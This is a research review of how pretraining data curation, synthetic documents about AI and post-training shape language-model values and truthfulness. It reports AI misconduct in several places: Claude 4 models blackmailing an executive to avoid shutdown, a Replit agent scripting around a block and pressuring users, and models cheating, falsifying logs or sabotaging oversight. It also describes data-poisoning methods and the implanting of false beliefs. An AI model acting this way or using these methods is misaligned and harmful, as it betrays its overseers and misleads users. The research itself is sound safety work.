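| When the team added the documents | Aligned examples: base | Aligned examples: post-trained | Misaligned examples: base | Misaligned examples: post-trained |
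|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| In an extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

The late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, against 5.5 billion for the version that ran throughout, but they changed the base models more. This is perhaps because the documents were fresh and, in the last version, made up half of the training data at that point. The late versions also provide the best evidence that text about bad AIs can do harm. The models with late misaligned examples did clearly worse than chance, including on the held-out questions, and still did worse than the baseline after post-training.

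Inserting the synthetic documents late in training is also much cheaper for a developer, who can try several versions on an existing base model. Training one of these models from start to finish cost about $35,000, while generating a billion tokens of synthetic documents cost about $500.

The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The full-length version lost the most, including 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, while the late versions lost about two points on average. The team trained each model only once, so it can't tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

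### Benign and harmful fine-tuning

For a harder test, the team fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training. Since the aligned model's good behaviour and any gains the baseline had made in post-training both survived this benign fine-tuning, the test is not evidence that values from pretraining last better than those from post-training. An early draft had reported that the baseline moved back towards its earlier behaviour, but the team withdrew that finding after repeating the test with more data.

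Adding good examples gave no consistent protection against emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to become bad in general. The team trained each of its four models on subtly dangerous advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model that had read millions of documents about virtuous AIs recommended "absolute censorship" as a policy for a ruler of the world. *Deep Ignorance* had expressed doubt that filtering could durably change propensities, and this result raises the same doubt about adding good examples.

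### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

The Geodesic models were too weak to work as agents, so the team could only ask them what they would do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a more capable model. The researchers started with a base model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Geodesic's aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither.

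All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents. They tested the models in three settings, each less similar to the documents than the last.

On Geodesic's own questions, the aligned copy behaved best and the misaligned copy worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models behaved much better overall.

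In chat, this order did not hold. The seven tests covered, among other things, deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, willingness to blackmail someone, and compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models. The aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on five tests. The aligned copy did better on blackmail, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents on every test.

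In the third setting, the models worked as agents and could, for instance, secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The aligned copy did best on tests of whether it would collude with another AI or falsify logs, and worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

OpenAI suggests that stories about either treacherous or trustworthy AIs may make misbehaviour a more salient topic, so that the model learns good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This would also help explain why Geodesic's misaligned examples, spread through pretraining, improved the model. But this mechanism differs from the one Turner proposed. If both kinds of story have the same effect, the model isn't simply imitating the characters.

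### Documents about a model's intended character

Anthropic has reported much better results with a different kind of text. The work began with a test in which an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes responded with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training, then almost entirely chats, had not taught the model how to behave when using tools, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories.

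The team based its remedy on Claude's constitution, a long document about the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. The researchers generated stories about AIs that live up to the constitution and documents that discuss it, then trained base models on both before any chat training. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

None of the stories was about blackmail, and many were about events as ordinary as a difficult conversation with a user. They described the AI's reasons and inner life, including how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

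Geodesic had less success with fiction. It inserted a loyal AI companion into out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, but these stories did much worse than the documents modelled on its test questions. The team suspects that too much of the novels' text was plot and scenery, or that its models were too small to generalize from gentle stories to high-stakes choices. Anthropic's models were far more capable and its stories focused on the AI's decisions, so the two results may be compatible.

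Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Models trained on the constitution documents started ahead and stayed ahead. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail scenario and related tests. Anthropic changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so a released model's score can't show how much the documents contributed. One of those other changes, training on three million tokens of chats in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas, was enough alone to cut Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

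### Tests under less friendly conditions

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had little work that year, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents describing dispatchers that did one or the other.

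They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The examples didn't show which motive was behind the choice, and the documents largely determined what the models learned. When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on documents about profit.

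The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

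Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a separate 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

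The documents did somewhat better at filling gaps in the fine-tuning examples. The team fine-tuned models on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the largest model scored 53% if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. The benefit shrank when the documents only described those two rules, without worked examples. This is a problem for the more ambitious hopes for the method, since developers want good behaviour in situations they can't demonstrate in advance.

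Even harmless later training can erase the effect. In another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, a model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 77% on a test of compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After training on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the models scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 their scores were practically equal, even though the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

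### Why the results differ

OpenAI says one possible reason for its weak results is that it used too few documents. But it used 340 million tokens, not much less than the 500 million in Geodesic's late versions, and Anthropic saw a benefit from only 14 million tokens of stories. Baines and colleagues tried amounts up to a billion tokens and found that the amount mattered less than small changes in the fine-tuning data.

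When the documents were added is not a convincing explanation either. Geodesic's model that received them only late in training did as well after post-training as the one that received them throughout. Earlier insertion might still hold up better against heavy reinforcement learning, but nobody has tested this. Model size doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, since the documents changed the behaviour of Baines and colleagues' largest model when later training did not determine the motive.

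Stronger post-training explains more of the difference in results. Geodesic's models had no reinforcement learning, while in OpenAI's chat and agent tests the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents a model was trained on. The documents seem to set a default that persists unless later training rewards something else. Anthropic's success and the charter model's collapse both fit this pattern.

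The choice of test probably explains much of the rest. OpenAI reproduced Geodesic's effect on Geodesic's own questions but not elsewhere. Even the held-out questions had the same format, broad subject and author as the linked ones. These questions show that a model has learned which answer a good AI would give, more than how the model tends to behave. The blackmail test is better evidence because the model has to act, but so far the favourable results on it come mainly from one company, whose documents and training methods outsiders can't fully reproduce.

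Geodesic Research has accordingly moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining, with the aim of giving a model a starting point that later training will not easily spoil. It now says that adding examples of well-behaved AI is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models with production-scale post-training, and it regards long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks as perhaps the most important source of misalignment.

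*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt. The researchers invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave for research purposes when the token appears, but otherwise behave well. They then fine-tuned the model on the kind of dangerous advice that had corrupted all four earlier models, with the token in every prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The rates of broader misbehaviour were 17% and 41%, respectively.

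The method did not work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought some of the bad behaviour back. A simpler technique, which needs no special documents, did better on risky advice and about as well on broader misbehaviour. The developer includes an instruction to give harmful advice in the fine-tuning prompts, then removes that instruction afterwards.

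## The case that post-training decides a model's values

Geodesic Research came to see long reinforcement learning as perhaps the main source of misalignment. The AI Futures Project goes further, arguing that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values because the safety training and reinforcement learning that follow both matter much more. If so, curating pretraining data could still limit what a model knows, but it would be a poor way to decide how the model behaves.

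### The AI Futures argument

According to the project, deployed assistants behave as their developers trained them to. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly acted like a helpful assistant and not like the Terminator. Claude also seemed to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write online care less about these things. Even its unintended habits, such as flattering users, looked more like side effects of post-training rewards than like anything in the pretraining text.

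The project then predicts that reinforcement learning on hard tasks will shape future models even more. A model that earns rewards only by succeeding may come to pursue success for its own sake and treat rules as obstacles. The project cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited an important file despite instructions not to. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to talk users into making the edit.

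The project also expected reasoning training's share of computing to grow from 1–10% to about half by 2026. It assumes that this training's influence on values will grow with its share, but says it knows of no formal argument for this.

The main experimental evidence for this view comes from a 2025 study at Anthropic. Researchers trained Claude on invented articles that described it as habitually cheating on its training tasks, and the model then cheated more. Post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the effect, while training that only taught it how to format answers did not. The researchers concluded that such descriptions become self-fulfilling only when they are very prominent and later training does little to correct them.

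### Do assistants behave as their developers trained them to?

Post-training mostly does decide a model's values in ordinary conversations. But the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is mainly about situations that post-training didn't cover, where the evidence is less favourable to this view. Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail to the model falling back on stories about AI because its safety training had not prepared it for work with tools.

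Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe another case from Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to say that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock motive in writing about AI takeover. Marks and his colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. But the opening phrase practically forced the model to name a secret goal, so the result shows only that the model had kept this character from its pretraining text and doesn't show that it acts on the character's goals.

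The animal rights example shows that post-training can move a model far from the average opinion on the web. But the web contains plenty of writing by people who care about animals, so post-training may have made their outlook more prominent without creating it.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the role of reinforcement learning more directly in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, then compared them with the finished models. The tests included ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task and responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

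The two versions scored very similarly, which surprised the team. The team credits most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and warns against assuming the same of other companies' models.

This supports the view that post-training matters, but not the claim that reinforcement learning matters most. Commenters on the Google DeepMind post suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety may just be weak. Another commenter asked how the base models scored before fine-tuning. The post does not report those scores, so readers can't tell how much pretraining contributed. Reinforcement learning may also have had an indirect effect, if the models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had been trained with it.

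Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can change a model's character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance or law. In many cases the model became broadly misaligned. The effect was larger in a version without safety training, so the model's earlier training still mattered. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. This result is close to what the AI Futures Project predicts, and it fits OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning mattered more than which stories about AI a model had seen.

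The Gemini result may therefore reflect what Google rewarded more than how reinforcement learning works in general. The share of computing spent on a training stage is also a poor guide to its influence on values. A developer could spend half its computing budget on training that rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems, and still change the model's conduct less than a small set of examples would.

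### Tracing opinions through post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how the opinions models express change across the stages of post-training. They took 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, and rephrased them where necessary. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's "value" on a topic is the average probability of each of these three stances. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages over a training stage, and drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the average gets close to its highest or lowest point.

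The team started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. It fine-tuned them on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. Neither dataset was made to teach opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models learned these leanings from their training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

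Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation on two popular datasets then changed little, but their figures are less clear-cut. On climate change, one method raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, which don't look negligible beside the shifts from fine-tuning.

They suspected that these datasets have little effect because the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style and not in opinion. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The results depended on the method:

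- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point, left opinions on immigration almost unchanged.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive. When they were opposed, it moved the model only part of the way.
- SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer is sufficiently more probable than the other, raised support by 0.15.

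Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. Their study is good evidence about the opinions a model expresses, but an opinion about immigration differs from a tendency to deceive or seek power. They leave pretraining's contribution to future work. The speed of the change is consistent with both sides of the argument. A model might adopt a neutral manner within a few hundred steps because fine-tuning is powerful, or because it had already learned from the web how a neutral commentator writes.

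### Why deleting examples often fails

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), by the same Google DeepMind interpretability team, reports that removing the worst fine-tuning examples often does a poor job of reducing a bad trait, which is surprising if those examples cause it. The team studied three traits of fine-tuned Gemini models: committing blackmail in a contrived test, doubting that the year is 2026, and expressing distress when a user keeps saying the model is wrong.

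The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, varied which model wrote the answers, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers blackmailed and doubted the date, while the one trained on Olmo's original answers, which two other companies' models had written, largely did neither.

Next, the team looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where an answer involved playing a role. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

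| Answers on the suspect prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Deleted, along with the prompts | Gemini | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |

Replacing between 5% and 8% of the answers removed the trait, while deleting them had almost no effect. The team's explanation is that related behaviour in the remaining examples still produces the trait. Those examples may contain milder versions of it, or they may all suggest the same kind of character, who would also doubt the date. The sources of blackmail were hard to identify, but adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request increased it.

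Models trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often, but they were also the least likely to use it when they did notice. This suggests that their being too weak to notice it doesn't fully explain the result. The results are preliminary, and the team still doesn't know which features of the remaining data pass on a trait.

For curation in general, the experiment suggests that deleting examples does little to change a model's propensity when the remaining data still reflects it. Replacing them also shows the model what to do instead. Maini and colleagues saw a similar pattern in pretraining, where rewriting harmful pages made models safer than dropping those pages did. This should apply less to knowledge, since a model can't learn a laboratory method from the remaining text unless that text contains enough clues to work it out. Deletion could also work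 better on web text, which comes from millions of authors, than on the Gemini answers, which all came from one model with consistent habits.

Expressions of distress, by contrast, became less common with the Olmo prompts, but the choice of teacher made little difference. After the same fine-tuning, Olmo's base model showed significantly less distress than Gemini's, so some of this trait seems to come from pretraining.

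### Elasticity

Those who think pretraining matters more can point to how easily further training undoes post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason, which they call elasticity. Suppose a developer trains a model *p*₀ on an alignment dataset *D*ₐ to get *p*₁. The model is elastic if some simple procedure, using a dataset far smaller than *D*ₐ, can bring *p*₁ back to within a fixed distance of *p*₀.

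They measure this distance by compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the encoded length divided by the original length shows how well the model fits that kind of text. Their theorem considers a model that has learned from a large pretraining set and a small alignment set, and then receives a small amount of other data. The model's fit to each set gets worse in inverse proportion to the size of the set:

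|*D*ᵢ| × Δ*KL*ᵢ ≈ the same constant for every dataset *i*.

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of the dataset, and Δ*KL*ᵢ is the increase in the gap between the model's predictions and that dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Olmo 3 was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. If the formula held exactly, new data would disturb what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

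The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the data as one pool, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In practice, order matters a great deal. Geodesic found that a small set of documents added late in training changed base models more than a much larger set spread throughout.

Ji and colleagues support the theory with two kinds of experiment. To test resistance, a model's tendency to stay as pretraining left it, they saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and vice versa. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when later versions imitated earlier ones, though in one case the two losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721).

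They also tested rebound, the tendency of more thoroughly aligned models to revert faster. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples started out best but declined fastest and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the team takes as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes rebound using the spring analogy, in which deeper alignment stretches the model further from its resting position and so strengthens the pull back.

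Rebound increased with size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining in versions of the small model TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Larger models and those with more pretraining declined faster at first and more slowly later.

These experiments don't clearly show a return to pretraining, because the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour. A model trained on unsafe answers may become unsafe simply because it learned from them. Larger models may have changed faster because they often learn from fewer examples. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

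Harmless further training is a better test, and its results are mixed. Training on mathematics brought back differences between Maini's models that post-training had hidden, while Geodesic's models mostly kept the scores they had after post-training. A model can also revert to good behaviour. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then removed almost all of the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. GPT-4o had already been post-trained, so it returned to the behaviour of a trained assistant, not a base model.

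### Safety training in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation of why safety training is fragile. They compared how Llama 2 and Gemma models predicted each token of harmful answers before and after alignment. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, because alignment had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal.

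A base model can complete a refusal by itself if it is given the opening words. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that people who begin this way rarely go on to help. Similarly, an aligned model is much more likely to give a harmful answer if its response doesn't start with its usual refusal.

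This supports the idea that post-training selects a pattern the model already knows. But it may result from common training methods, which give a model little practice at stopping partway through a bad answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin badly and then turn into a refusal, which made it much harder to manipulate. It also held up better under benign fine-tuning, though adversarial fine-tuning could still break it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged form of preference optimisation that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Post-training can evidently affect more of an answer than the early models suggested.

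### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues offer a broader account of what post-training selects. In their persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, so the model moves towards the kind of persona that would give the answer in that example.

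This would explain emergent misalignment. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a client's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it isn't evidence of malice, and the broader misalignment doesn't appear.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, on part of the model's pretraining data. They then compared the features' activity before and after training the model on bad advice, and strengthened or weakened the features whose activity had grown most. One feature affected misalignment more than any other. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the models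 trained on bad advice. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features represented sarcasm.

The experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning can use something the model learned earlier, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates nothing new, because a tool trained on pretraining data is best at finding features that were already there. Wang and colleagues note that longer fine-tuning might require other tools. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

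In one of their own experiments, post-training had produced a preference that influenced the text even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. They wrote an unfinished user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model usually gave heads and tails about even odds.

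Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Reinforcement learning can teach a network to play chess at a superhuman level with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a character from pretraining. They expect much more post-training to give language models more opportunities to develop goals without such a character, though they saw no obvious sign of this as post-training grew in 2025.

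### Writing values or selecting them

The two sides disagree about whether post-training gives a model new values or selects among values it has already learned to imitate. If post-training selects among existing values, curation determines which characters are available and which one the model falls back on in unfamiliar situations. If it gives the model new values, curation only sets a starting point that enough later training can replace.

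*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) comes close to a suitable test. A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and developers usually build it from a base model too. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma bases, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the two families still had different value biases. They traced these biases to differences in the base models' predictions. Pretraining can therefore influence post-training through the reward model as well as through the model being trained. But Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining text, so the study can't show which documents were responsible.

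A decisive experiment would vary only the pretraining text. Researchers could choose a trait that is rare in human writing, such as an AI's ease with being switched off, and make two copies of the same corpus. They would remove every character with the trait from one copy, add many to the other, and pretrain a model on each. Both models would then get identical post-training that demonstrates the trait, in amounts ranging from a few hundred examples to long reinforcement learning. This would require using the same teacher and any reward model for both.

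If post-training mainly selects among traits learned in pretraining, a model that never encountered a trait in pretraining should need many more demonstrations to acquire it than a model that did. It should also apply the trait less reliably in new situations and lose it sooner under harmless fine-tuning. If post-training creates values, a moderate amount of it should make the two models indistinguishable, even in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The AI Futures Project's view implies that any remaining gap should shrink as the amount of reinforcement learning increases.

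Baines and colleagues' charter experiment was a small version of this, in which a few conflicting examples largely overrode the documents. But the documents came in midtraining, when the models had already learned a great deal about fairness and profit. Full pretraining runs would have a similar difficulty, because a model can combine familiar traits into a character absent from its training data. The most useful result would therefore be the number of demonstrations needed to make up for the missing text.

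## Whether data curation makes models more truthful

Truthfulness depends partly on what a model has learned and partly on how it tends to behave. A model may produce a false statement because it never learned the fact, or repeat a common mistake because that is what people usually write. Its output may also contradict what it has learned, as when it hides that it cheated on a task.

Data curation addresses ignorance and repeated mistakes more directly than lying. Adding accurate text should help a model learn facts, and removing false text should make it less likely to repeat popular errors. To lie about a fact, a model must first have learned it, and even a perfectly accurate corpus wouldn't stop later training from rewarding deception. The stories about honest AI characters described earlier are meant to reduce lying, but they can't correct factual errors, such as false claims about vaccines.

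### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition, conspiracy theory or other misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

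Lin and colleagues call the second answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is highly probable given the model's training text. Imitative falsehoods should become more common as models learn their training data better, because the models will also reproduce people's mistakes more closely. Errors like GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 should become rarer.

The results fitted this prediction. The team counted an answer as true if it contained no false claims, so "no comment" counted as true. They scored separately whether answers were informative.

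| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, told to be truthful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The larger models gave fewer vague answers and more answers that were specific but false, while giving no fewer that were both true and informative. The prompt telling the largest model to be truthful mostly reversed this shift by making the model noncommittal. A person with internet access gave answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

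The team chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, which would make that model look less truthful. But on the other 380 questions, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, showed the same trend. Larger models did better when the team changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions didn't cause the trend.

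The trend soon reversed in models that developers had trained or prompted differently. InstructGPT learned from human preferences, WebGPT could search the web, and an Anthropic model was trained to act as if it had been given a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. Without that prompt, Anthropic's model also became less truthful with size. Gopher is the only one of these early examples that involves curation. DeepMind had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. Gopher also became more truthful with size, but it differed from GPT-3 in too many other ways to show that the filtering was responsible.

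Newer models do much better. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a score of about 85 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, but the model was given retrieved documents, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of the 2021 models. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date, and the questions have been public long enough that newer models may have learned the answers.

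### How much false text it takes

Researchers have more often tested the reverse of curation, adding false text to see what it does. In the best-known example, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues used a language model to write false medical articles and added them to the Pile, one of the datasets Longpre and colleagues had filtered.

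In one test, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that harmful content then rose by 4.8%. This figure measures how often models completed adversarial prompts with harmful text, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, so it may overstate the risk to a patient asking an ordinary question. The effect is modest, but producing it takes little effort. The team generated 150,000 articles in a day, and NYU Langone, the hospital system where it works, describes how someone could hide such articles in a web page's invisible code for crawlers to collect.

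The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, perhaps because an exam that covers all of medicine has few questions on any one subject. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o also did about as well on three common medical tests after fine-tuning on poisoned medical examples as it had before. A developer who judges a data filter only by such scores could therefore miss both the harm done by false text and the benefit of removing it.

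As a remedy, Alber and colleagues checked the model's output against a database of known medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, though nearly a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls comprehensive expert screening of the training data itself impractical and prohibitively expensive.

Falsehoods learned in pretraining can also survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Invented chats made up 0.1% of the text. In these chats, an assistant gave wrong answers to factual comparisons or always preferred one of two products. The researchers tested whether the models assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, using questions worded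 differently from those in training. The bias remained after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The largest model generated the false claim that Texas was smaller than California, with false areas to match.

Chats in which the assistant complied with harmful requests had no such lasting effect. The post-training data included safety examples, which would have counteracted those chats, but it presumably contained little about the area of Texas. This suggests that false facts may last because later training doesn't contradict them. The invented chats also closely resembled real conversations with an assistant, so misinformation on web pages might have a weaker effect.

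A small share of false text matters less when there is plenty of true text on the same subject. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France, and varied how much of it was false. They defined a model's belief as

Δ*LL* = log *p*(true answer | question) − log *p*(false answer | question),

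which is positive when the model finds the true answer more probable. When 10% of the text was false, the models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false text, this rose to 27–33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55%. The changes tended to come suddenly. With only false text, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens. TruthfulQA scores hardly moved, so this benchmark also missed the loss of specific facts.

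These results are compatible with the medical study because the percentages measure different things. A million tokens is a tiny part of a 100-billion-token dataset but could be a large part of its text about vaccines. If so, a developer could also reduce the effect of misinformation by adding accurate text on the subject, without finding every false page.

### Teaching a model falsehoods on purpose

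Some researchers want to implant false beliefs in language models, for example to replace dangerous knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply such beliefs take hold. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a long description of a world in which the claim was true, including the reasons for it and its consequences. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 varied documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. The team mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and used the result to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant.

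The models applied the claims as well as repeating them. One that learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F was tested on tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the beliefs persisted after the model was warned that it had just learned something false, and after a debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept such prompts more readily, but those models still abandoned the claims when challenged.

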